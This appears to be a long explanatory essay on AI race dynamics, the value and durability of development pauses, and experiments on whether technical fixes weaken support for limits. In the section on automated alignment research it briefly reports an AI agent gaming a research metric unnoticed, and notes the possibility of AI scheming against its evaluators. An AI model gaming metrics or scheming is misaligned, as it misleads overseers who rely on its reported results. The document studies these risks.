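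### The safety-performance tradeoff

Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company, yet several years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before. A 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe showed how this could happen, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned the paper's model into an interactive web app.

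In the model, a developer can build a more capable system if it accepts a greater chance of disaster. A safety advance makes a system with the same performance less dangerous. The developer can then keep that performance at lower risk or build something more powerful. People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the safety benefit by taking more risk. Companies in a race have a stronger reason to take more risk, because a cautious company may lose to a less cautious one. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

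Safety does improve if developers have reached a limit on performance, beyond which further progress is too expensive. A company that cares little about safety may already be building the most powerful system it can, so a safety advance can't lead it to go further, and the risk falls. Safety research is therefore most certain to help when companies are reckless. If they are somewhat careful, an advance is sure to help only if it is large enough to bring them to the limit. A smaller one may just lead them to take more risk. The model assumes that safety research doesn't raise the limit. If it does, even companies at the limit would offset some of the safety gain by building more powerful systems.

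### A worked example

The formulas in this example are invented for illustration. Two rivals choose performance levels p₁ and p₂. The first wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so a rival with twice the other's performance wins two times in three. The winner then uses its system, which avoids disaster with probability 1 − cp, where p is the winner's performance. A smaller c means better safety methods. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, while defeat and disaster are both worth 0.

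The first rival's expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − cp₁)

Higher performance improves the odds of winning but makes victory more dangerous. At the best choice these effects balance, so the derivative with respect to p₁ is zero:

p₂(1 − cp₁)/(p₁ + p₂)² − cp₁/(p₁ + p₂) = 0

The rivals are identical, so in the symmetric equilibrium both choose the same p. The equation becomes (1 − cp)/(4p) = c/2, or 1 − cp = 2cp, which gives

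cp = 1/3

The risk of disaster is one third, however good the methods become. If researchers halve c, both rivals double p, which makes the technology twice as powerful but no safer.

Now suppose a law caps performance at P. While cP is above 1/3, the cap changes nothing, because the rivals stop below it anyway. Once cP is below 1/3, both would like to exceed the cap, so both stop at it and the risk is cP. Better methods then reduce the risk. The table uses a cap of 4.

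| c | Performance without cap | Risk without cap | Performance with cap | Risk with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 33% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 33% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025 | 13.3 | 33% | 4 | 10% |

Steering works here because the law also restrains developers, and with better methods the law can allow more performance. With the original methods, the law would need a cap of 1 to bring the risk down to 10%, which is only a quarter of the performance that the better methods allow.

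Both rivals would welcome the cap. In the last row, it raises each one's chance of a safe victory from 33% to 45%, because neither loses ground to the other. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar argument by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. He says AI companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

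### Which assumptions drive the result

The one-third risk depends on the model's assumptions. If the odds of winning depend on the squares of the performance levels, so that a small lead counts for more, the risk is one half. With three rivals, it is two fifths. If a safe defeat is worth half as much as a victory, it is one fifth. In all these variations, better methods still do not change the risk.

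In published models, races are more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022) found this under most conditions in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calculated the odds of winning with the same kind of formula as the worked example. In that model, developers drop all restrictions if an advantage is decisive enough, even when they value victory far less than they fear catastrophe.

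The models differ on whether more competitors raise the risk. Polborn found that the risk can be highest with two rivals, because when there are more, a small gain in performance is less likely to change who wins. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing an industry among more companies raises the risk, because each spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

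The constant risk in the worked example results from three other assumptions:

- **Only relative performance matters.** Both rivals can double their performance without changing the odds. If the odds depended on the difference between them instead, better methods could even raise the risk. The model by Trager and colleagues also has a case in which total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.
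- **Better methods cut the danger by the same proportion at every level of performance.** If they worked only on moderately capable systems, a developer that went further would lose their protection, which would be a reason to stop.
- **Performance is free.** If each unit costs k, the risk becomes c/(3c + 4k), which falls as methods improve. With k at 0.05, halving c from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the risk from 20% to 14%.

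The last assumption is the least realistic for frontier AI, which needs enormous amounts of computing power. High costs act as a soft cap, so developers probably offset less of the safety gain by taking more risk than they do in the example.

### How much of the gain remains

A more detailed model suggests that racing cancels part of the gain from safer technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among research on more capable systems, safety research and serving customers. The starting scenario assumes, rather than finds, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the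 risk falls only to 66%. Across a range of improvements, racing cancels 26–34% of the gain.

Gan also tried making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The racing companies sped up, but the risk still fell from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on the pace reduced it to 4%. Most of that reduction came from the limit, which would cut the risk to 6% even without the extra safety research. But Gan holds each company's share of computing power for safety fixed, so the model leaves out any decision to cut that share when better methods arrive.

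There is also a little evidence about how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely to advance one and a half steps and earn more. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

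Risk compensation predicts more unsafe choices in the 60% group than in the 90% group, but there was no significant difference. Players responded more to each other: they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns need confirmation, because Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analyses after the data had not supported their original hypotheses. The 10% group differed more from the other two, so people may still compensate for a large improvement in safety. In the experiment, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm those who had been careful.

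### Races between states

Making a weapon safer can lead a government to use it for the first time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Their knowledge grows over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states. The model uses "enmity" to measure how bad it is to lose to the rival compared with suffering the disaster.

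In one example with fairly low enmity, one state leads another. Both always use the most powerful version of the technology if each attempt to use it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state may wait. Above 20%, the leader may wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. An advance that cuts the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

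This is displacement, even though nobody has been misled about the danger. The states held back because the weapon was dangerous, and the improvement removed enough of the danger to end their restraint but not enough to make the weapon safe. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remain.

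Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to sometimes withhold safety results until they would reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. This is close to Bostrom's idea of speeding up the safer technologies first. In the model, reducing enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk, so diplomacy is safer than a small technical improvement.

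### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

States or companies that hold back have a reason to keep doing so in a stag hunt, where each does best by holding back if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. These figures produce a stag hunt only if winning is not attractive enough to outweigh the added risk of extinction.

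Let V be the value to you of surviving after you win, and M the value of surviving after both sides go slowly, with extinction worth 0. If your rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5V and going slowly is worth 0.9M, so rushing is better only if V is more than 1.8 times M. If V is less than that, the race is a stag hunt.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more general condition. Suppose a lasting pause is worth 0, victory is worth W, doom is worth −D, and the chance that a newly built superintelligence brings doom is q. If the rival pauses, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D), and then the race is a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good.

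A reader objected that the gain from victory might be as large as the loss from doom, since the winner could control vast resources, or a leader might hope to avoid dying of old age. Even in a stag hunt, each side has to be sure that the other is waiting, and the essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

Safer technology can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Take Carlsmith's figures and suppose that V is 1.3, M is 1, and surviving the rival's victory is worth 0.5. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.65 and waiting 0.9, so you wait. Now suppose better methods cut the risk to 20% if anyone rushes and to 2% if nobody does. Rushing is then worth 1.04 and waiting 0.98, so you rush even if the rival waits. The rival reasons the same way, so you both rush and the risk rises from 10% to 20%. But if both sides had already been rushing, the same methods would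 have cut the risk from at least 50% to 20%.

A different kind of safety progress has the opposite effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and a safety threshold that rises at a steady speed. The companies face no risk of disaster at or below the threshold, and the risk grows as the leader moves further above it. Under permanent pacing, both companies advance only as fast as safety does. When the danger is low, perpetual racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Both are equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, much as in a stag hunt, and only pacing is an equilibrium when the danger is high.

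Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. It makes a race less dangerous, but it has a stronger effect in letting careful companies grow faster, so they gain less by racing. This result and the finding that safer technology can lead developers to take more risk can both be right, because they involve different kinds of safety work. Methods that make reckless development less deadly weaken the case for restraint, while methods that speed up careful development strengthen it. Even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new systems before release, since a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

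### When only cautious companies adopt safeguards

These models mostly assume that everyone can use a safety advance. In an argument that appeared in 2026, the trouble is that only some companies will. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI also improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own systems for research.
2. Companies with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
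3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without legal enforcement, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

It follows that every new safeguard puts the cautious companies further behind, until a reckless one is far ahead. When regulation is weak, strong safety research would then be worse than weak research, because weak research would produce fewer safeguards and cautious companies could still compete for the lead.

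The claim that leads grow is plausible, but the top companies have so far had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Anyone who makes the argument has to expect their capabilities to diverge.

Whether safety research slows cautious companies depends on the kind of research. Safety measures take time and computing power, a burden often called the alignment tax. Research showing that a company needs more safeguards raises the tax, while research that makes safeguards more effective, or reduces the time and computing power they need, lowers it. In the worked example, a cautious company that accepts at most a 5% risk can choose a performance of 0.05/c. If researchers halve c, the company can double its performance, while a reckless rival that has already reached the limit gains no speed. Better methods would then help the cautious company catch up, contrary to the argument's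 prediction.

Which developer leads matters less if any of them could cause a catastrophe, even though reckless companies are more dangerous. Polborn assumes that the least restricted system sets the risk for everyone, so slowing a cautious company would not change the danger unless its rivals reacted.

The claim about uneven adoption has some support. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are both rationally keeping the alignment tax as low as they can. Companies can adopt safeguards together without a law. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan adds that the accord does not limit speed, so each company has as much reason to race as before.

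The argument also leaves out how rivals respond to a cautious company. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down too if one company can credibly commit to slower, safer development. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction from applying the same limit to all three. With a smaller prize for winning, rivals might even speed up if one company slowed down modestly.

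Subsidising the more cautious company does not reliably improve safety either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so.

Even if all four premises are true, they support common rules rather than less safety research. A safeguard that every company must adopt slows the reckless ones too, and regulators can't require it until someone has invented it.

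## Models of timing: what a pause is worth and how long it can last

The simplest models of timing assume that a society can stop and restart AI development at will, whereas models of races assume that nobody restrains the rivals. Timing models are used to estimate how long the society should wait, which depends on how quickly alignment research reduces the danger. Real pauses also weaken over time, because a secret programme can catch up faster and faster, so planners need to know how long a pause will last.

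### When another year of delay pays

Suppose a society can launch superintelligence at any time t. The launch causes a catastrophe with probability R(t), which falls as alignment research advances. Until the launch, people face a yearly hazard h from dangers that safe AI would remove, such as disease. Their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − R(t))

Waiting raises this chance as long as

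−R′(t) / (1 − R(t)) > h

The numerator is how fast the launch risk falls. The denominator is the chance that a launch would succeed, because someone who dies during the wait loses a safe future only if the launch would have gone well. With R at 20% and h at 0.75%, waiting another year is worthwhile if research cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Let h be 0.75%, and let alignment research cut R at a constant proportional rate r. Waiting then pays until R falls to h/(h + r). If the risk starts above that level at R₀, the best delay is

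T = (1/r) × ln(R₀(h + r)/h)

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk (r) | Waiting pays only while the risk is above | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 43% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 7.0% | 10.5 years |
| 20% | 30% | 2.4% | 7.0 years |
| 5% | 10% | 7.0% | None |
| 5% | 30% | 2.4% | 2.4 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, a pause is worthwhile only if research is fast enough that r is above 3%. Once r passes about 9%, faster research makes the best pause shorter, because the work finishes sooner, but also increases the chance of survival. Launching at once gives an 80% chance of survival, while the best pause gives 86% at an r of 10% and 93% at an r of 30%.

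Alignment work can thus substitute for a pause or complement it, depending on when the work happens. Past work reduces the need to wait because it lowers the starting risk, while the prospect of rapid future work makes waiting more valuable.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar rule and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also worried that selfish actors would accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, because a new technique could reduce the risk enough for a selfish actor to accept it while leaving it far too high for everyone else.

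The rule can give the wrong answer if research is about to speed up, because it compares only the next moment's gain and loss. Suppose r is 1% for two years and 30% after that. Following the rule means launching immediately, which gives an 80% chance of survival, but waiting about nine years gives 91%.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting stance, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep their death rate as low as that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would let them live about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if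 the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also lets the launch date vary and finds that waiting is often better. If the risk falls by 10% a year, he calculates that the best delay is 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If research instead halves the risk each year, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% is 2.6 years.

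Bostrom expects research to go fastest once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for five years of preparation. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for a few months and 25% for another year, before progress slows again. If the risk was 20% at the outset, the best pause begins when the system is ready and lasts 9.4 months. If society could also speed up the preparation, the best launch date would be 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

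Bostrom argues for restraint at the right moment. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. He also prefers a policy that responds to safety tests over a fixed date. In one scenario, using tests that fairly safe systems usually pass lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

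In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent. The label fits Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the capability, but not the delays of many years that are optimal in his simpler models when the risk is high. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the paper's premise, pointing out that a count of life-years leaves out living people's concern for their children and for humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he endorses the person-affecting stance only as part of a more plausible view.

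### Which background risk to count

Bostrom's short delays depend heavily on the death rate he assumes. He takes people to have 40 years left on average and sets everyone's yearly risk of death at 1/40, or 2.5%. Carlsmith considers this much too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short pause, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, whereas Bostrom's model treats them as equally likely to die in any year. The difference in death rates is the main reason that a risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, justifies only 8.1 months of delay in Bostrom's model but 10.5 years in the worked example.

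Carlsmith also thinks that ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. For humanity as a whole, the downside of waiting is the chance that something else ends civilisation first, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this chance at roughly 0.1% a year. In the worked example, with a starting risk of 20%, using that figure lengthens the best delay from 10.5 to 30 years when r is 10%, and from zero to 79 years when r is 1%.

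Carlsmith estimates that a pause is worth continuing if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects alignment research to reduce the risk that quickly for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He criticises advocates who would continue a pause until someone formally proves that AI is safe, because waiting has its own dangers. These could grow during a pause, for instance if existing AI systems help more people to make biological weapons.

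### What researchers would do with the time

The value of r depends on who does the research and what the pause allows them to do. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, although most proposals for slowing AI rely on it.

Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay.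 If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Human researchers are the most familiar source of progress, but Carlsmith calls them scarce and slow. If alignment is hard and only humans work on it, the pause would have to be very long. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than ten years. Detailed computer emulations of human brains could work faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology.

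Carlsmith prefers to have AI systems do the research, and there is now strong evidence that they can do some of it. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine AI agents looked for a better way to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher instead of the correct answers. After 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on the correct answers.

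Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the wider task of proposing training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users, while preserving the model's general ability. The agents significantly reduced all ten. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Part of this advantage probably came from repeated testing, which AI agents can do cheaply.

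All ten failures already had benchmarks, so the agents could see whether an idea worked. The most worrying failures may have no such test, and then someone must judge which research to trust.

Judging the work can be hard even with a metric. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes a researcher who knew the task well but did not notice that an AI agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers a worse possibility, that the AI is scheming against the people who evaluate its work.

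AI labour could therefore raise r a great deal for measurable problems, but the gain is uncertain for unmeasurable ones. A pause that relies on AI labour must also leave researchers enough computing power and access to capable systems, so it is harder to police than a complete shutdown.

### Why a pause erodes

A unilateral pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it cannot become permanent, but he notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead. A coordinated pause can last longer, until someone who ignores it catches up.

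Better algorithms make that easier. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At this rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth could need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

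A pause might slow this progress, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Research on algorithms is also much harder to detect than a large data centre. Carlsmith concludes that a broad coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, especially if the limits tightened as algorithms improved. He is much less confident that it could enforce them for decades.

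Computing power also keeps growing during a pause if chip makers continue to work. This growth helps anyone who cheats during the pause, and it might cause a jump in progress afterward.

### How long rivals would keep a treaty

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, and those ideas at first account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

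If both countries pause, their capabilities stay fixed while their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret programme that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a secret programme and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

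Whether the treaty survives depends on what each country expects to gain. Gan uses these illustrative payoffs:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race. If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both end up with 1.0. A country that cheats and has probability p of being caught in time can therefore expect 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is no better than the 2.5 from complying if p is at least 32%.

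Inspectors who have 12 months can reach a 32% chance of exposing a programme with fairly light monitoring, which would take 31 months on average to expose one. With less time, they need more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a shared pause compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on inspections. In the example, 1.5 covers enough monitoring only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

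The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the treaty is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
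| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The treaty term in the last row is an example of steering that prolongs restraint. It commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. The pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. In some race models, safer technology makes racing more attractive, but here the extra safety research stops if the treaty breaks down, so it makes only cooperation safer.

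Gan also proposes tightening the inspection standard over time. Requiring inspectors to find any violation within a year is adequate in the first month of the pause, but in month 12 a violator needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Alternatively, the countries could schedule an earlier restart.

These terms would matter for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training could take place only in audited facilities. The 60-month pause would be more than three times as long as the treaty in Gan's main example.

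Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though the original leader would reach the final stage of development first if it restarted on schedule. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with those from the rest of the model, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the treaty works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

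The benefit of the pause is just as sensitive to assumptions. A two-year mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can stop the other's system from causing harm. If it cannot, the risk is still 79%.

The shrinking response time is a firmer result, because it follows from the growth of computing power. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop that growth. But algorithms would still improve, and researchers would have less computing power for automated alignment work.

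## Experiments on whether a technical fix weakens support for limits

Models of pauses and treaties mostly leave out voters, who have to live with a limit's drawbacks for as long as it lasts. The reassurance effect is the hypothesis that people would stop supporting a limit if they heard that experts were solving the problem. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning some people to read about a technical fix and others to read a different text or nothing, then asking everyone how strongly they support a limit.

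Most of these experiments concern climate change, where the limit is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions, often through a carbon tax. Two of the technical fixes are solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight back into space, usually with particles sprayed high in the atmosphere, and carbon removal, which would take carbon dioxide out of the air. Neither is quite steering, because neither changes how people burn fuel, but both could make cutting emissions seem less urgent. Researchers call this danger moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people insured against fire may take less care to prevent one.

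### Solar geoengineering

An early German experiment found the opposite of moral hazard. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015), more than 650 people could spend money on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Those who had learned about spraying particles did more to offset emissions than those who had not.

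An American experiment pointed the same way, but less clearly. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 people how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had first read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among the rest. If the text had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The gap was 3.5 points and statistically significant after Cherry and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds and opinions. But one of those opinions was how well the tax would work, which people were asked after the reading. The text might have influenced their answers, so the unadjusted comparison is safer, though it is inconclusive.

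*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports a stricter test on 2,284 Americans. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance, and hid the study's purpose by also giving people texts about abortion and gene editing. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third read nothing about the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence in a quiz and could give it to a climate charity. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% did so, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other two. Clicks on a real climate petition and support for a carbon tax also differed little between the groups.

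Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did not find an effect, so they also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. They excluded a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who donated, and of more than about a fifth of a point in support for the tax on a five-point scale. Smaller effects remain possible. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results are compatible with a fall of almost three percentage points in the share who donated, or nearly a fifth of the donors.

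In the largest experiment, Merk and Wagner (2024) showed about 340,000 people on Facebook messages about climate change, some of which mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal. Mentioning either mostly had no effect on people's willingness to support a large environmental charity.

An experiment with 2,509 Americans in April 2024 suggests that balanced information has so little effect because the remedy slightly alarms people rather than reassuring them. People who read about the risks and benefits of spraying particles supported eight climate policies about as much as those who did not. But they became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and more worried that, without cuts, the world would have to use unproven and harmful technologies. These shifts were modest, at 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's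 answers vary).

### Carbon removal

Carbon removal sounds less frightening, and one study did find that reading about it can reassure people. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults. Reading about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which was associated with lower support for policies to cut emissions.

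This is an indirect effect, and the evidence for its second step, that feeling less threatened lowers support for climate policies, is weaker than the evidence for the first. The experiment randomly assigned the texts but could not randomly assign how threatened people felt. People who feel less threatened may oppose climate policies for other reasons, such as their politics. An indirect effect also does not show that total support fell, because the same text could raise support in some other way.

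The same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, ran two more experiments, published in 2022, to test whether earlier results differed because of how the technologies were described. They varied whether people also read about the effects of climate change, such as heat waves and rising seas. They found no moral hazard this time, so the 2017 result is a serious possibility but not an established effect.

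### When an easier measure is available

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from six experiments, published in 2019, on a much less dramatic remedy: a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan by default. The experiments compared it with a carbon tax, which would cut emissions much more but cost people more. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Fewer people chose the tax when the nudge was available, even though they could have chosen both.

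The participants in one experiment were graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. All considered both measures, but half decided about the tax before they heard about the nudge.

| Participants | Tax | Nudge | Support for tax without the nudge, or before hearing of it | Support with the nudge, or after deciding on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
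| 201 adults | Carbon tax | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 802 adults, who read that the tax would be painful | Carbon tax | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 641 policy graduates | Carbon tax | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| | Higher social security tax | Retirement savings | 64% | 54% |

The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. To reduce support, a nudge had to seem to address the same problem as the tax. The fall in the last row might be due to chance, but the environmental results are consistent. The researchers pooled them and found an average fall of 0.30 standard deviations, which is small to moderate by the usual conventions.

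The nudge reduced support for the tax partly because people overestimated how much the nudge would achieve. Even the policy graduates rated the green energy nudge as slightly more effective than the tax. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% when they considered the nudge first but also learned how little it would achieve. Support for the nudge hardly changed, so people who understood its limits still wanted it, but as an addition to the tax.

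### Why the findings differ

The effect depends on how strong the remedy sounds. In a 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues, Americans supported emission cuts less after reading that solar geoengineering would leave little else to do. A more moderate description did not have this effect. Merk and Wagner likewise found effects only with extreme messages and messengers. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner said that extreme descriptions can produce moral hazard or its opposite, but sensible ones produce neither.

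A drastic remedy can also make the problem seem worse. People may conclude that climate change must be very bad if scientists are seriously considering putting sulphuric acid into the sky. A change to the default electricity plan reassures people without frightening them, which may explain why the mildest remedy weakened support the most.

But the experiments also differed in method. In the nudge studies, people could adopt the easier measure on the spot and feel that they had done something, while in most of the geoengineering studies they only read about a technology that might never be used. An experiment that let people vote for solar geoengineering as a policy might find more displacement.

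Cost may matter too. In the last nudge experiment, support for the tax was 73% when people learned that the revenue could lower other taxes. That fits the idea that people choose an easy measure to avoid a painful one. But in another experiment, the nudge reduced support for the tax by about eight points whether or not the tax was made to sound more painful, even though the more painful description itself greatly reduced support.

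Differences between groups of people are less reliable. Cherry and colleagues found that information about geoengineering raised support for the tax only among people with egalitarian or communitarian views. In the April 2024 experiment, any increase in support seemed to be among people who were not liberal or who worried less about the climate. Neither pattern is reliable enough to predict who would be reassured by news of a technical fix.

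### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied what people hear about progress in AI safety and then measured their support for regulation or a pause, though several have tested related messages.

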